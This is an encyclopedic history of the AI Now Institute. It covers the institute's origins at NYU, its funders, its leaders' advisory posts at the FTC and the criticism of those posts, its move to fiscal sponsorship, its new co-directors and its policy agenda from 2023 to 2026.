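# The AI Now Institute's departure from New York University and its change of leadership, 2022–2023

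## AI Now at New York University, 2016–2021

The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) and the power of the companies that build it. It began at New York University (NYU) and says it has been an independent organisation since mid-2022. In September 2022 its co-founder Meredith Whittaker became president of Signal, the non-profit that runs the encrypted messaging app, and two colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, became the institute's directors.

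### From a symposium to an institute

AI Now was originally the name of an event. In May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops on AI, each with an academic or non-profit co-host. The last took place in New York on 7 July, co-hosted by the Information Law Institute, a research centre at NYU's law school. Google Open Research and Microsoft Research also supported the event, according to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). The two chairs were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker, who worked at Google and had founded its Open Research group.

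About a hundred experts attended a closed workshop during the day, for which the organisers had sent out short primers, and a free public programme in the evening. The AI Now Institute later listed the subjects as inequality, labour, health care and ethics; the May announcement had also promised financial markets. NYU Law, in *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), reported that Crawford said what was at stake was who would benefit most from AI systems, "who gets to decide how these systems work", and who would face the risks. A report with recommendations followed.

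A year later AI Now was still an "initiative" when it held its second symposium, on 10 July 2017 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017) lists the themes as research on bias in machine learning, AI policy under the new Trump administration, and legal rights. When Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) set out their next findings in *AI Now 2017 Report*, they wrote as members of an institute at NYU that would officially open in November.

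NYU celebrated the launch on 15 November 2017. According to the university's announcement, NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford and Whittaker joined the faculty of the Department of Technology, Culture and Society at Tandon, the engineering school. Six parts of the university signed on as partners: Tandon itself, the business school, the law school, the education school, the Center for Data Science and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. These partnerships were probably as valuable as office space to a group that wanted lawyers and sociologists to work on the same problems as computer scientists. The announcement gives no figure for university funding.

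According to the same announcement, both founders still had company jobs, Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as the lead of Google's Open Research group. The institute partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Its advisory board included a California Supreme Court judge, a former White House technology official, the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and Sherrilyn Ifill, then head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

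### Three legal forms

AI Now has had three legal forms. It was first an institute at NYU, then a project of a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants and handles administration for a group without charitable status of its own. The AI Now Institute named its sponsor as Aspiration, of San Francisco. By late 2026 AI Now was a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US non-profit that is exempt from federal income tax and to which donations are usually tax-deductible.

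| Form | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-based institute | The university | The university, which receives grants in its own name | The university's trustees, with the institute's director reporting to a dean or provost |
| Fiscally sponsored project | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor, which normally keeps a percentage as a fee | The sponsor's board |
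| Separate 501(c)(3) organisation | The organisation itself | The organisation itself | The organisation's own board |

All three arrangements rely on a tax exemption, since NYU and Aspiration are also 501(c)(3) organisations. They differ in whose exemption the group uses, and so in who makes the final decision on a contract or a hire. An institute inside a university cannot sign a lease or a grant agreement, because it is legally part of the university. If its researchers leave, unspent grants normally stay with the university unless it and the funder agree to move them.

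Fiscal sponsorship takes more forms than the table shows. Usually, the sponsor absorbs the whole project, including its staff and funds. In a looser arrangement, the project is a separate legal entity that hires its own staff and receives donors' money through the sponsor. New research groups often choose sponsorship because they can start work without first setting up payroll and accounting. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru chose it for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which she founded in December 2021, a year after Google dismissed her. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* reported that the institute opened with $3.7 million from foundations and became a sponsored project of the charity Code for Science & Society.

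AI Now's status changed more than once, so calling it "independent" is unclear without stating what it was independent of. A group can be independent of a university and still have a fiscal sponsor, or it can refuse corporate money while remaining part of a university.

### The first agenda

The largest publicly described early grant came from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago philanthropy. In 2017 it awarded $1.5 million over four years and three months as general support, which AI Now could spend on its work as a whole. The foundation includes the award in *New York University*, a list of its grants to the university, because NYU was the legal recipient.

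MacArthur's description names four areas of work:

- "from bias to inclusion", which concerns AI systems that treat groups of people unequally;
- labour, unemployment and "the future of opportunity";
- basic rights and liberties;
- critical infrastructure and safety.

AI Now planned to conduct empirical research, analyze policy and hold public events, much of it through partnerships "across industry, academia, civil society and affected communities". Its stated aim was for AI to benefit as many people as possible, with its harms kept in check. Companies were to be collaborators. The four areas did not include concentrated power, AI Now's later term for the control that a few technology companies have over data, computing power, markets and policy.

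MacArthur also called AI Now "an independent, interdisciplinary research effort based at New York University". In 2017, "independent" probably meant that nobody outside the group chose its research questions. It cannot have meant independence from the university, which employed the founders as faculty and received the grant, and it can hardly have meant independence from the technology industry, since one founder worked at Microsoft and the other at Google. AI Now used the word in a different sense when it called itself independent from mid-2022.

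MacArthur made four smaller grants connected with AI Now: $25,000 for the 2016 symposium, $10,000 for the 2017 one, and $15,000 and $40,000 for workshops in 2018 and 2019. With the larger grant, they total $1.59 million. Some of the work was heading toward litigation. At the workshops, specialists who bring court cases against automated decision systems in employment, social benefits and criminal justice met to compare strategies. The partners in 2018 were NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

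If the main grant began in 2017, it ran out between spring 2021 and spring 2022, shortly before AI Now became independent of NYU. An expired grant makes a move easier because there is less money to transfer, but any link to AI Now's departure is speculation.

### Corporate and other early funders

The fullest list of AI Now's former funders comes from an unfriendly source, InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks the money behind non-profits. Its profile, *AI Now Institute*, contains mistakes, including a founding date of 2007, but for the funders it cites AI Now's own "About" page as it stood in June 2024. The former supporters listed are Microsoft Research, DeepMind (the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014), MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

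In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), published by The Intercept, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab wrote that AI Now was "partially funded by Microsoft, Google, and DeepMind". InfluenceWatch, which is at the other end of the political spectrum from The Intercept, lists Microsoft and DeepMind but not Google. The former researcher may have included Google because it supported the 2016 symposium, which predates the institute, or may have counted DeepMind's money as Google's. Neither source gives amounts, so they don't show what share of the institute's work the companies paid for.

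The line between corporate and philanthropic money was also thinner than the list suggests. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a $27 million fund at MIT and Harvard, and by The Intercept's account most of its money came from two technology investors, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. Omidyar also founded Luminate, for which the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, records a grant to AI Now of $1.5 million in 2017. The directory has the same entry twice, which is probably a duplicate. (Omidyar funds The Intercept as well, as the article disclosed.)

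The Intercept's author also made a broader accusation against company-funded work on "ethical AI". Companies can hope that a controversial technology such as facial recognition goes unregulated, accept mild rules that require technical adjustments, or fight laws that restrict or ban its use. The author argued that the work promoted the first two outcomes and helped to prevent the third, because it shifted public debate towards voluntary principles and removing bias from software. The article presents AI Now as one of several university centres and institutes with industry funding and leaders from industry.

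Most of the article's evidence, however, concerns the Media Lab and the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon set up in 2016. In late 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement for California's courts on algorithms that score defendants before trial. The author and three colleagues objected that the statement treated the question of whether to use such scores at all as a question of better data. AI Now was also a member of the Partnership, according to the Partnership's undated page *AI Now Institute*, but the article gives no example of AI Now softening its research to suit a funder. The workshops on suing over algorithms suggest that it did not, because they fit the restrictive kind of regulation much better than the voluntary kind, and AI Now ran them in the same years it had company money, or soon after.

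The companies' support had begun by December 2019, when The Intercept reported it. AI Now currently states that, as of mid-2022, it operates independently "and does not accept funding from corporate donors". The sentence gives no date for the last corporate payment, which could have come well before the move. On the same page, AI Now maintains that none of its funders, "past or present, corporate, foundation-based, or educational", could dictate its findings.

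### Who held which post by 2021

Whittaker was the institute's faculty director, according to a later AI Now biography. She had left Google by then and was also Minderoo Research Professor at NYU, a post that shares its name with one of AI Now's funders. Kak, the director of global policy and programmes, had arrived in September 2019 from Mozilla, where she was a policy adviser. West was a research scholar. InfluenceWatch lists her as co-executive director from August 2018, but that is four years too early and is more likely the month she joined.

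The date of Crawford's exit is less clear. She was effectively a co-director at the launch, though without the title. By June 2024, according to InfluenceWatch, she was no longer active at AI Now and was working at the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research. She could have left before or after the institute's departure from NYU, and nothing links her exit to the 2022 change of leadership.

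### "The Steep Cost of Capture"

At the end of 2021, Whittaker published a six-page essay about the technology industry's hold over academic AI research in *interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the previous decade's progress in AI owed little to new scientific ideas and a great deal to data and computing power, which a handful of companies own. Researchers who want to work on modern AI therefore need those companies' resources. The companies in turn gain influence over what universities study and what the public can find out about AI and the business behind it.

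The claim about scientific ideas is the easiest part to dispute, but her conclusion does not rely on it. As long as leading research requires more computing power than universities can afford, academics depend on whoever has it, whether or not the decade's ideas were good.

Whittaker compared the situation to the Cold War, when the US military paid for much of American science, shaped what scientists worked on and punished some who dissented. Her modern examples, as summarised by Biometric Update, included doctoral programmes with industry sponsors, company offices on campus, and a partnership in which Amazon and the National Science Foundation funded research to define "fairness". She also criticised a Stanford University centre recently set up to study "foundation models", which she considered a new name for large language models, a technology that already had prominent critics.

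She thought that companies dealt with criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often groups that work on "AI ethics", as she wrote in passages that Antonio Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, circulated on a mailing list. In her view, they also favoured technical remedies that treat discrimination as faulty code, such as bounties for finding bias in a system. Engineers then judge what counts as bias, and scholars who study race or political economy without a computer science degree have no standing. The Intercept had made a similar complaint two years earlier, in an article whose list included the institute she directed.

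Whittaker wrote the essay in 2021, under her own name, and posted a copy on the research archive SSRN on 20 June 2022, around the time AI Now became independent. The essay did not announce the institute's departure, and the remedy it proposed was for scholars to name the industry's influence openly and examine the compromises in their own working conditions. Whittaker described critics "within, and beyond, academia" as being in the same "treacherous position", and did not suggest that they would be safe once outside a university.

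## From the Federal Trade Commission to independence and new directors, November 2021–March 2024

Around the time Whittaker's essay appeared, she and her colleagues Kak and West took posts at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, named them senior advisers on AI on 19 November 2021. AI Now left NYU about seven months later and had new management by the end of 2022.

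### Advising the FTC

The three joined the Office of Policy Planning, which works on the agency's long-range policy. The FTC announced that they would belong to "an informal AI Strategy Group" with Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham University law professor, and would advise on new technologies alongside the agency's technologists. Whittaker's title was Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign of more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition. Kak had recently researched the regulation of biometrics.

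The FTC had approached them, according to the AI Now Institute, which describes the invitation as an honour and "a significant opportunity for impact".

Little is public about what they worked on. On 6 December 2021, less than three weeks after the announcement, the news site Protocol reported that the agency's AI advisers were opposing a White House proposal from which the biggest cloud-computing companies stood to gain. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, reposted part of it in EPIC's *The FTC’s AI advisers are fighting a White House plan* (2021), because the story quoted one of its lawyers, Ben Winters. The plan was for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. If the large cloud companies supplied the computing power, the scheme could deepen the dependence that Whittaker had just described in her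 essay. The advisers may well have held this view before they joined the agency. (Winters later became a fellow at AI Now.)

Khan described the duties more fully in September 2022, in the FTC's reply to senators who had asked about the agency's unpaid consultants. The consultants wrote memos, helped plan information sessions for staff and summarised technical research for the teams working on cases. They could also question engineers at companies under investigation directly, and had access to confidential information when their duties required it.

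### Who paid them, and for how long

On the day of the appointments, the AI Now Institute posted a notice titled "AI Now Team Members on Government Detail". A government detail is a temporary assignment of an outside organisation's employee to a government agency. The usual legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and the legal scholars Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) describe such assignments as an important way for agencies to fill gaps in expertise. The outside employer can keep paying the person's salary, as Senator Chuck Grassley (2023) explained in a letter to Khan about a different group of FTC staff, fellows from the Federation of American Scientists.

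"Detail" was probably a loose description, however. By Khan's count, only one person in the Office of Policy Planning worked there under the 1970 Act, so at least two of the three AI Now advisers must have had some other arrangement. The agency had appointed nine others in the office as unpaid consultants or experts under a separate law.

Kak and West were almost certainly in this second group. Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups*, an undated article apparently from late 2023, quotes from their job descriptions, and the wording is nearly identical to Khan's summary of the unpaid consultants' duties. Whittaker's position is less clear. Khan named two consultants who had advised her directly, both competition specialists, and Whittaker was not one of them, despite her title. She may have reported to the chief technologist like the other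 technology experts, or had a different kind of appointment.

If the FTC did not pay them, someone else probably did, most likely NYU, which employed them when they were appointed, and then Aspiration after the institute moved. This inference rests on the word "detail" and the agency's use of unpaid consultants, and no published account confirms it.

The end dates are only approximate:

- Kak finished her term in 2022, according to her biography on the institute's website, the AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak*.
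- Whittaker had "recently completed a term" when she supplied a biography to a United Nations forum on internet policy, the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Meredith Whittaker*. It is undated, but she was already at Signal.
- West was "a former FTC adviser" by 5 July 2023, when the news site Cyberscoop quoted her, according to a press list kept by the AI Now Institute.

AI Now wrote in April 2023 that the strategy group had disbanded, as InfluenceWatch notes.

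Capacity, a trade publication on communications infrastructure, reported in 2021 that Whittaker "will be leaving" AI Now for the FTC. This seems to have been a misunderstanding. AI Now still counted her as a team member, and her later biography lists no post between NYU and Signal except the FTC term.

### Criticism of the appointments

The first official criticism came from the FTC Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, which issued its *Audit of the FTC’s Unpaid Consultant and Expert Program* (2022) on 1 August 2022. The audit's two main findings were that the programme lacked "a comprehensive system of controls" and that the agency chose its unpaid experts without a uniform or transparent procedure. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeated both findings. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts*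 (2022), the use of unpaid experts began at the end of the Trump administration, and Khan expanded it in 2021.

Eight Republican senators, led by Mike Lee of Utah, wrote to Khan on 18 August. Federal rules bar consultants from making final policy decisions or doing the work of regular employees. The senators quoted the inspector general's opinion that some of the job descriptions came close to a policy function, and asked for the name, CV and affiliations of every unpaid consultant since January 2021. Their letter does not mention AI Now or anyone who worked there.

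Khan replied on 9 September. She wrote that the consultants gave advice but made no decisions, that federal employees supervised them, and that each had filed a confidential financial disclosure, received ethics training and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The agency had not advertised the posts. Its staff had contacted people with a public reputation in fields where the agency lacked expertise, including AI. She also corrected the senators' count of 14 unpaid consultants in the Office of Policy Planning. Five of the 14 were other kinds of staff, including three on loan from other federal agencies.

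Khan (2022) made the same case in *Questions for the Record* when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the FTC should use consultants employed in the industries it regulates. Khan answered that the law permits agencies to hire outside experts, paid or unpaid, to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The critics were largely right about procedure, and the FTC more or less conceded this by promising to rewrite its manual, document each consultant's scope of work and standardise recruitment. It also amended the existing job descriptions before sending them to Congress. The new versions stated that the consultants would not determine policy, but they also included work on enforcement, which the original descriptions for Kak and West had not mentioned, according to Fox News. Either their work had grown since November 2021 or the first descriptions were incomplete. Neither possibility reflects well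 on the agency's record-keeping, though neither shows that the two women did anything improper.

Several later complaints continued the argument without naming AI Now. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee asked for documents in October 2022 (House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022)). In an opinion article, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argued that budget limits are for Congress to set and that an agency should not use free labour to get around them (RealClearMarkets' *Beware of Unpaid Consultants In Federal Agencies* (2023)). Steidler counted ten unpaid consultants, which fits Khan's nine in the policy office plus one in the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

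Two other inquiries also concerned outsiders at the FTC and are easily confused with this one. Grassley's letter of January 2023 was about fellows whose salaries came partly from a programme linked to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz opened an investigation into technology companies' funding of federal salaries, announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Both inquiries were about influence from the technology industry, whereas AI Now's critics objected to influence from the industry's opponents.

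Criticism of AI Now itself came from conservative media. Fox News named five of its staff who had advised the FTC: Whittaker, Kak, West, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur. It added that everyone then on the institute's team page had advised the agency at some point. Three of the four donors AI Now listed at the time, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, had also funded other groups whose staff went to work for Khan. The fourth was Luminate. In June 2024 the Daily Wire made a similar argument centred on Pierre Omidyar, who was behind both Luminate and the Omidyar Network. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, the Daily Wire claimed that groups funded by Omidyar, including AI Now, used their influence to place people in regulatory agencies.

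Fox News supported the charge of influence partly by noting that AI Now published a report calling for stricter rules on biometric data in April 2023, and that the FTC adopted a policy statement on the subject about a month later. This timing is weak evidence, since an agency is unlikely to draft and approve such a statement in a month, and Kak's term had ended the year before. The article offers better evidence that the FTC credited advisers from AI Now with help on at least two posts on its website in 2023 and a report to Congress in 2022.

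The advisers had some influence, which is what the agency had recruited them for, but that doesn't show that the donors had any. As far as the accounts go, neither article identifies a donor who asked for an appointment or a policy. The critics have a reasonable point about money. If foundations were paying the salaries of advisers who worked for a regulator, the public had an interest in knowing it, and neither the FTC's announcement nor AI Now's notice made the arrangement clear.

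AI Now did not respond to Fox News, and the FTC declined to comment. The Open Society Foundations replied that its grantees "give voice to people outside of Washington, in Washington". The American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group the article also criticised, replied that big business had long had a revolving door with government. The group said it was glad to see the FTC hire people who were not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists.

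### The move to Aspiration

AI Now left NYU while its leaders were advising the FTC, or soon afterwards. The earliest dated sign of the move is a $170,000 general support grant from the Ford Foundation for AI Now's research on the ethical use and regulation of AI. The foundation gave the money to Aspiration, AI Now's fiscal sponsor, instead of NYU.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2021 | The FTC announces the appointment of Whittaker, Kak and West |
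| March 2022 | Ford's grant period begins |
| April 2022 | Ford approves the grant |
| Mid-2022 | AI Now is operating independently, by its own account |
| 6 September 2022 | Whittaker announces that she will be Signal's president |
| 12 September 2022 | Whittaker starts at Signal |
| February 2023 | Ford's grant period ends |

Foundations do not normally approve a grant through a sponsor that has not yet agreed to take on the project, so AI Now and Aspiration must have had at least a provisional agreement by April 2022. They had probably been talking for weeks or months before that. Whittaker's job at Signal was announced five months after the approval, so her move cannot have prompted the institute's move.

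Even so, she may already have been planning to leave. She had been on Signal's board since 2020, and she and Signal's leaders had designed the new position of president together, which would have taken time. If she knew in early 2022 that she would go, the institute might have wanted a home that did not depend on her professorship. But nothing published supports this, and the dates fit equally well if the institute decided to leave NYU for its own reasons and she found another job that summer.

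The grant does not show that AI Now had left NYU by March. A sponsor can hold a project's money while the project's staff are still on a university payroll, and AI Now's staff may have moved over in "mid-2022". The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee's research* also names a "Cadence Project Committee". This may have been the body that represented AI Now in its agreement with Aspiration, since sponsors often deal with a project through such a committee.

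### The missing explanation

AI Now and NYU do not appear to have published a reason for the separation, and neither do Whittaker, Kak or West. AI Now's "about" page gives the mid-2022 date but does not mention NYU.

Whittaker explained her move to Signal in *A Message from Signal's New President* (2022), which she posted under the name meredith-signal. She said she would work on Signal's strategy, finances and public communications, and called the job "a happy step on a long continuum, not a dramatic change". She described a career in "industry, academia, and government" and a long-standing interest in alternatives to the surveillance business model. Her statement that Signal was "not made for pristine academic speculation" refers to the app and its users, and the message does not mention AI Now or NYU.

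Any account of why the institute left is therefore inference. Whittaker's essay on the industry's hold over academic research may describe the motive, but AI Now could have refused corporate money and stayed at NYU, and the essay did not recommend that critics leave their universities.

The FTC work is another possible explanation. Corporate donors would have been awkward for people advising an agency that investigates technology companies, and the FTC's ethics staff gave its consultants individual guidance on conflicts of interest and outside employment. This could explain why AI Now stopped taking corporate money, if it had not stopped already. It is a much weaker explanation for the break with NYU, because the FTC routinely took advisers from universities, including Sylvain and the economist John Kwoka, who were named in the same announcement.

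A third explanation is that AI Now wanted to do a different kind of work. It now calls itself a policy research institute and describes its approach as finding "actionable policy windows" and working with a coalition of allies. A small organisation that manages itself can respond to a bill or a court decision faster than a university centre that needs approval for contracts and hires. After working at a regulator, its leaders may have valued that speed more than academic partnerships. This explanation best fits what the institute did next, although events can look more planned in hindsight than they were.

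### From managing director to co-executive director

The dated evidence suggests that Kak and West became co-executive directors later than 2022, the year often given. Both were already running the institute before they took the joint title.

InfluenceWatch, citing Kak's LinkedIn profile, dates her appointment as co-executive director to September 2022, the month Whittaker started at Signal. People who have held several titles at an organization often list only the current one on LinkedIn for the whole period, so the profile is good evidence of when Kak took charge but poor evidence of her title at the time.

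Press reports from 2023 describe a different arrangement. Vanity Fair called West "managing director" on 6 June, as did Cyberscoop and MIT Technology Review in July and Bloomberg Law on 12 September. Nature called Kak "director" on 27 June. Kak was probably executive director at the time, with West as the second-ranking officer. Four publications are unlikely to have used "managing director" over three months unless West or the institute was using it.

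*Make It Count*, West's piece on the Ford Foundation's website about concentration in the supply of computing power, also gives her older title, managing director. The piece is undated, but it refers to a report that AI Now published "in 2023". AI Now released its report on the subject on 27 September of that year, so West probably still held the title in late 2023 and perhaps in early 2024.

The earliest datable use of the joint title is in an AI Now Institute team update, which announced that "Amba and Sarah will continue to lead the Institute as co-Executive Directors". The update is undated, but it describes AI Now as approaching a year since its 2023 Landscape report, a survey of AI policy published on 11 April, which places it around March 2024. The word "continue" could mean that they already shared the title, or only that they were already leading the institute. The change therefore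 happened between mid-September 2023 and about March 2024, and it looks more like a promotion for West than a change of leadership.

The update also showed that the institute had begun to rely on people from outside its small core staff. Brian Merchant was joining as journalist in residence, and Frederike Kaltheuner would lead the institute's work on Europe and global governance. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and warfare, had become a faculty adviser. People also continued to move between the institute and government. Winters was leaving for the civil rights division of the Department of Justice, and another fellow, Anna Lenhart, had gone to the White House science office.

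Whittaker kept her ties with AI Now. She took part in one of its public discussions in July 2023, was its chief adviser by June 2024 and still held that position in late 2026. Kak joined the board of the Signal Foundation, the app's non-profit parent, in July 2023. For a time, Kak helped to oversee the organisation where Whittaker was president, while Whittaker advised or informally supported AI Now, which Kak ran. Kak has since left Signal's board, according to Tech Policy Press' *Amba Kak*.

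## The independent institute's agenda, money and legal status, 2023–2026

*AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), AI Now's first major publication outside NYU, came out on 11 April 2023. It was the first of two Landscape reports. The report credits Whittaker, who had started her job at Signal seven months earlier, with research and editorial help.

### "There is no AI without Big Tech"

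The AI Now Institute argues in the report that "there is no AI without Big Tech", by which it mainly means Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. In its summary of the report, the institute says these companies have three advantages. They have the most data on how people behave, and they buy other firms to get more. They own the computing infrastructure that AI requires, so start-ups rent it from them and are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". And because US politicians see AI as a race against China, they treat the companies as national assets and hesitate to restrain them.

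Kak and West set four priorities:

1. Companies should have to show that they are not doing harm, so that regulators and the public don't have to find the harm afterwards.
2. Specialists in different policy areas should work together. Google presented its Privacy Sandbox as a gain for privacy, for example, but Kak and West expected it to strengthen Google's own data collection and weaken its competitors.
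3. Campaigners should notice when companies embrace a policy in order to weaken it, and change tactics.
4. Reformers should look beyond legislation to worker organising and shareholder pressure. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, an order of Catholic nuns, had used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft on human rights and facial recognition.

The detailed proposals cover seven areas. Kak and West wanted strict limits on the data that companies may collect, tougher merger reviews, and passage of the antitrust bills that the previous Congress had not passed. They opposed any exemption for "general-purpose" systems such as ChatGPT in the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. They also called for curbs on biometric surveillance and the monitoring of workers, and for trade agreements that leave countries free to regulate software. The remaining proposal was to stop treating audits as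 the main answer to harmful AI.

### The burden of proof

The first priority would change the most. In most places, a company can sell software that scores job applicants from video interviews until a journalist, researcher or regulator shows that it discriminates. Under Kak and West's proposal, the company would first have to show that the software complied with the law and was fit for release. It could not sell software that claimed to read applicants' emotions, because Kak and West also propose banning emotion recognition outright.

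Kak and West mainly compared AI companies to banks. A large bank's decisions can damage the whole economy in ways nobody can predict in detail, and after several crises governments came to expect banks to show that they were controlling their risks. Kak and West argued that AI companies have similarly diffuse effects on the labour market and public information. They also pointed to food and medicine, where companies already have to meet similar requirements.

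Audits also produce evidence about a system, but the AI Now Institute objects to relying on them, partly because outside audits leave the search for harm to researchers and affected communities. These groups have far less money than the companies and often need the companies' permission to see the data. In August 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of NYU researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. In May 2023 West told Fast Company that relying on "under-resourced third parties" was "a fairly weak foundation", according to a press list kept by the AI Now Institute.

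Tests for bias also usually take place in laboratory-like conditions and reduce fairness to a few numbers. Auditors had no agreed standards, even though firms were already selling audits. But the political argument is the most persuasive. Washington State passed a facial recognition law, with Microsoft's support, when many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology. The law required audits and consultation, and the audit requirement gave legislators an alternative to a ban.

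Kak and West did approve of investigations in which a regulator checks a company against a clear legal standard, as the British privacy regulator did with the facial recognition firm Clearview AI.

Other advocacy groups thought AI Now had gone too far in its criticism of audits, or at least gave audits a larger role. In June 2023 several groups answered a call for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. Consumer Reports (2023) considered external audits necessary, provided that regulators could enforce clear legal standards. The Center for American Progress (2023) quoted AI Now's criticism with approval, but still expected audits to play "a key role in initial AI accountability measures". AI Now objected to audits as the *primary* response but accepted that they could ideally exist alongside bans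 and firm rules, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

Even if the burden of proof shifts to the company, somebody still has to check its evidence. A medicine is easier to test than a chatbot because a clinical trial has a defined patient group and outcome. A company would have no accepted way to prove its system harmless unless people first agreed on how to audit it for harm. Expensive approval procedures could also favour the largest companies and so work against the report's main aim. Outright bans avoid both difficulties, but they only suit uses that are unacceptable however well the technology works.

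### What changed the agenda

Grant records suggest that AI Now had begun to describe itself differently by early 2023. The Ford Foundation's 2022 grant was for research on "the ethical use and regulation" of AI. Its next grant, approved in March 2023, was for "diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry", according to the Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*. Foundations often take these one-sentence descriptions from the applicant's proposal, so they are better evidence of how AI Now presented its work than of how much the work had changed.

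The institute had written about power before. When Whittaker testified to a House committee, she listed *Discriminating Systems: Gender, Race and Power in AI*, a 2019 study she wrote with West and Crawford. She had already made most of the argument about data and computing power in her November 2021 essay on the industry's hold over academic research, and AI Now still cited the essay in 2025.

The essay predates three of the four most likely causes of the new agenda, and appeared in the same month as the fourth, the FTC appointments:

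- **Leaving NYU.** Whittaker wrote the essay as an NYU professor, so the university did not prevent this kind of criticism. The 2023 report complains of "universities shutting down critical research centers", but it names none, and nothing links the remark to NYU.
- **New directors.** Kak and West wrote the report, but West had worked on power with the founders, and Whittaker helped with the report itself.
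- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and Ford's grant for work on concentrated power started in February 2023. AI Now was probably already describing its work in those terms by then. ChatGPT gave the report some of its proposals and a much larger audience, but is unlikely to have supplied the theme.
- **The FTC.** Kak and West wrote that their government experience "helped clarify the path for the work ahead", and many of their proposals concern mergers, data collection and the enforcement of existing law, which are the FTC's business.

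The FTC's influence is the best-supported explanation for the choice of remedies, though the agency presumably recruited the three advisers partly for views they already held. The theme came from inside the institute.

AI Now did come to expect less from the companies. The *AI Now 2018 Report* called for government regulation and also asked companies to set up "internal accountability structures that go beyond ethics guidelines", with representation for ordinary employees. By 2023 the institute was warning that companies used voluntary measures to head off stricter rules.

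### From regulators to public campaigns

The AI Now Institute's next publications each addressed part of the diagnosis. Its *Research* page lists a report on computing power in September 2023 and *AI Nationalism(s)*, on governments' industrial policies for AI, in March 2024. Two papers on military AI followed in June and October 2024, the second about the risks of using commercial systems in war. From then on, national security became a larger part of the institute's work, and later a larger part of its funding.

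The second Landscape report, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), appeared on 3 June 2025. It repeated the argument of 2023 and claimed that events had confirmed it. OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, although both had looked like challengers. The report added an economic argument, that AI was a bubble and companies were using government contracts and subsidies to protect themselves from its collapse.

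The audience had changed too. In 2023 Kak and West thought regulators were "primed for action". Two years later, after Donald Trump's return to the White House, Brennan and colleagues called the political environment "more bleak than ever before" and addressed "movement leaders" as well as policymakers. Their plan had five parts:

1. Show people how the AI industry works against their economic interests.
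2. Support worker organising, which they called the clearest path to protecting the public.
3. Adopt a "zero trust" policy, with firm legal limits and no reliance on companies' assessments of themselves.
4. Connect campaigners who work on separate issues, such as privacy and national security.
5. Propose public-interest innovation that does not have AI at its centre.

Data centres suited this strategy because they affect electricity bills and land use, which matter to people with no interest in AI policy. AI Now published a paper on nuclear regulation and AI in November 2025. In April 2026 it published a guide for state and local governments that want to stop data centre expansion. On 19 October 2026 it held a People's AI Assembly in New York with the media organisation More Perfect Union. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres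 at the assembly, according to a press list from AI Now.

The institute continued its work in Washington. According to its announcements, Kak testified in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Katie Wells, a senior fellow, testified in June 2026 to a House subcommittee on worker protection. On 11 June 2026 West appeared with witnesses from a technology trade association and two conservative think tanks at the hearing described on the Senate Banking Committee's page *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

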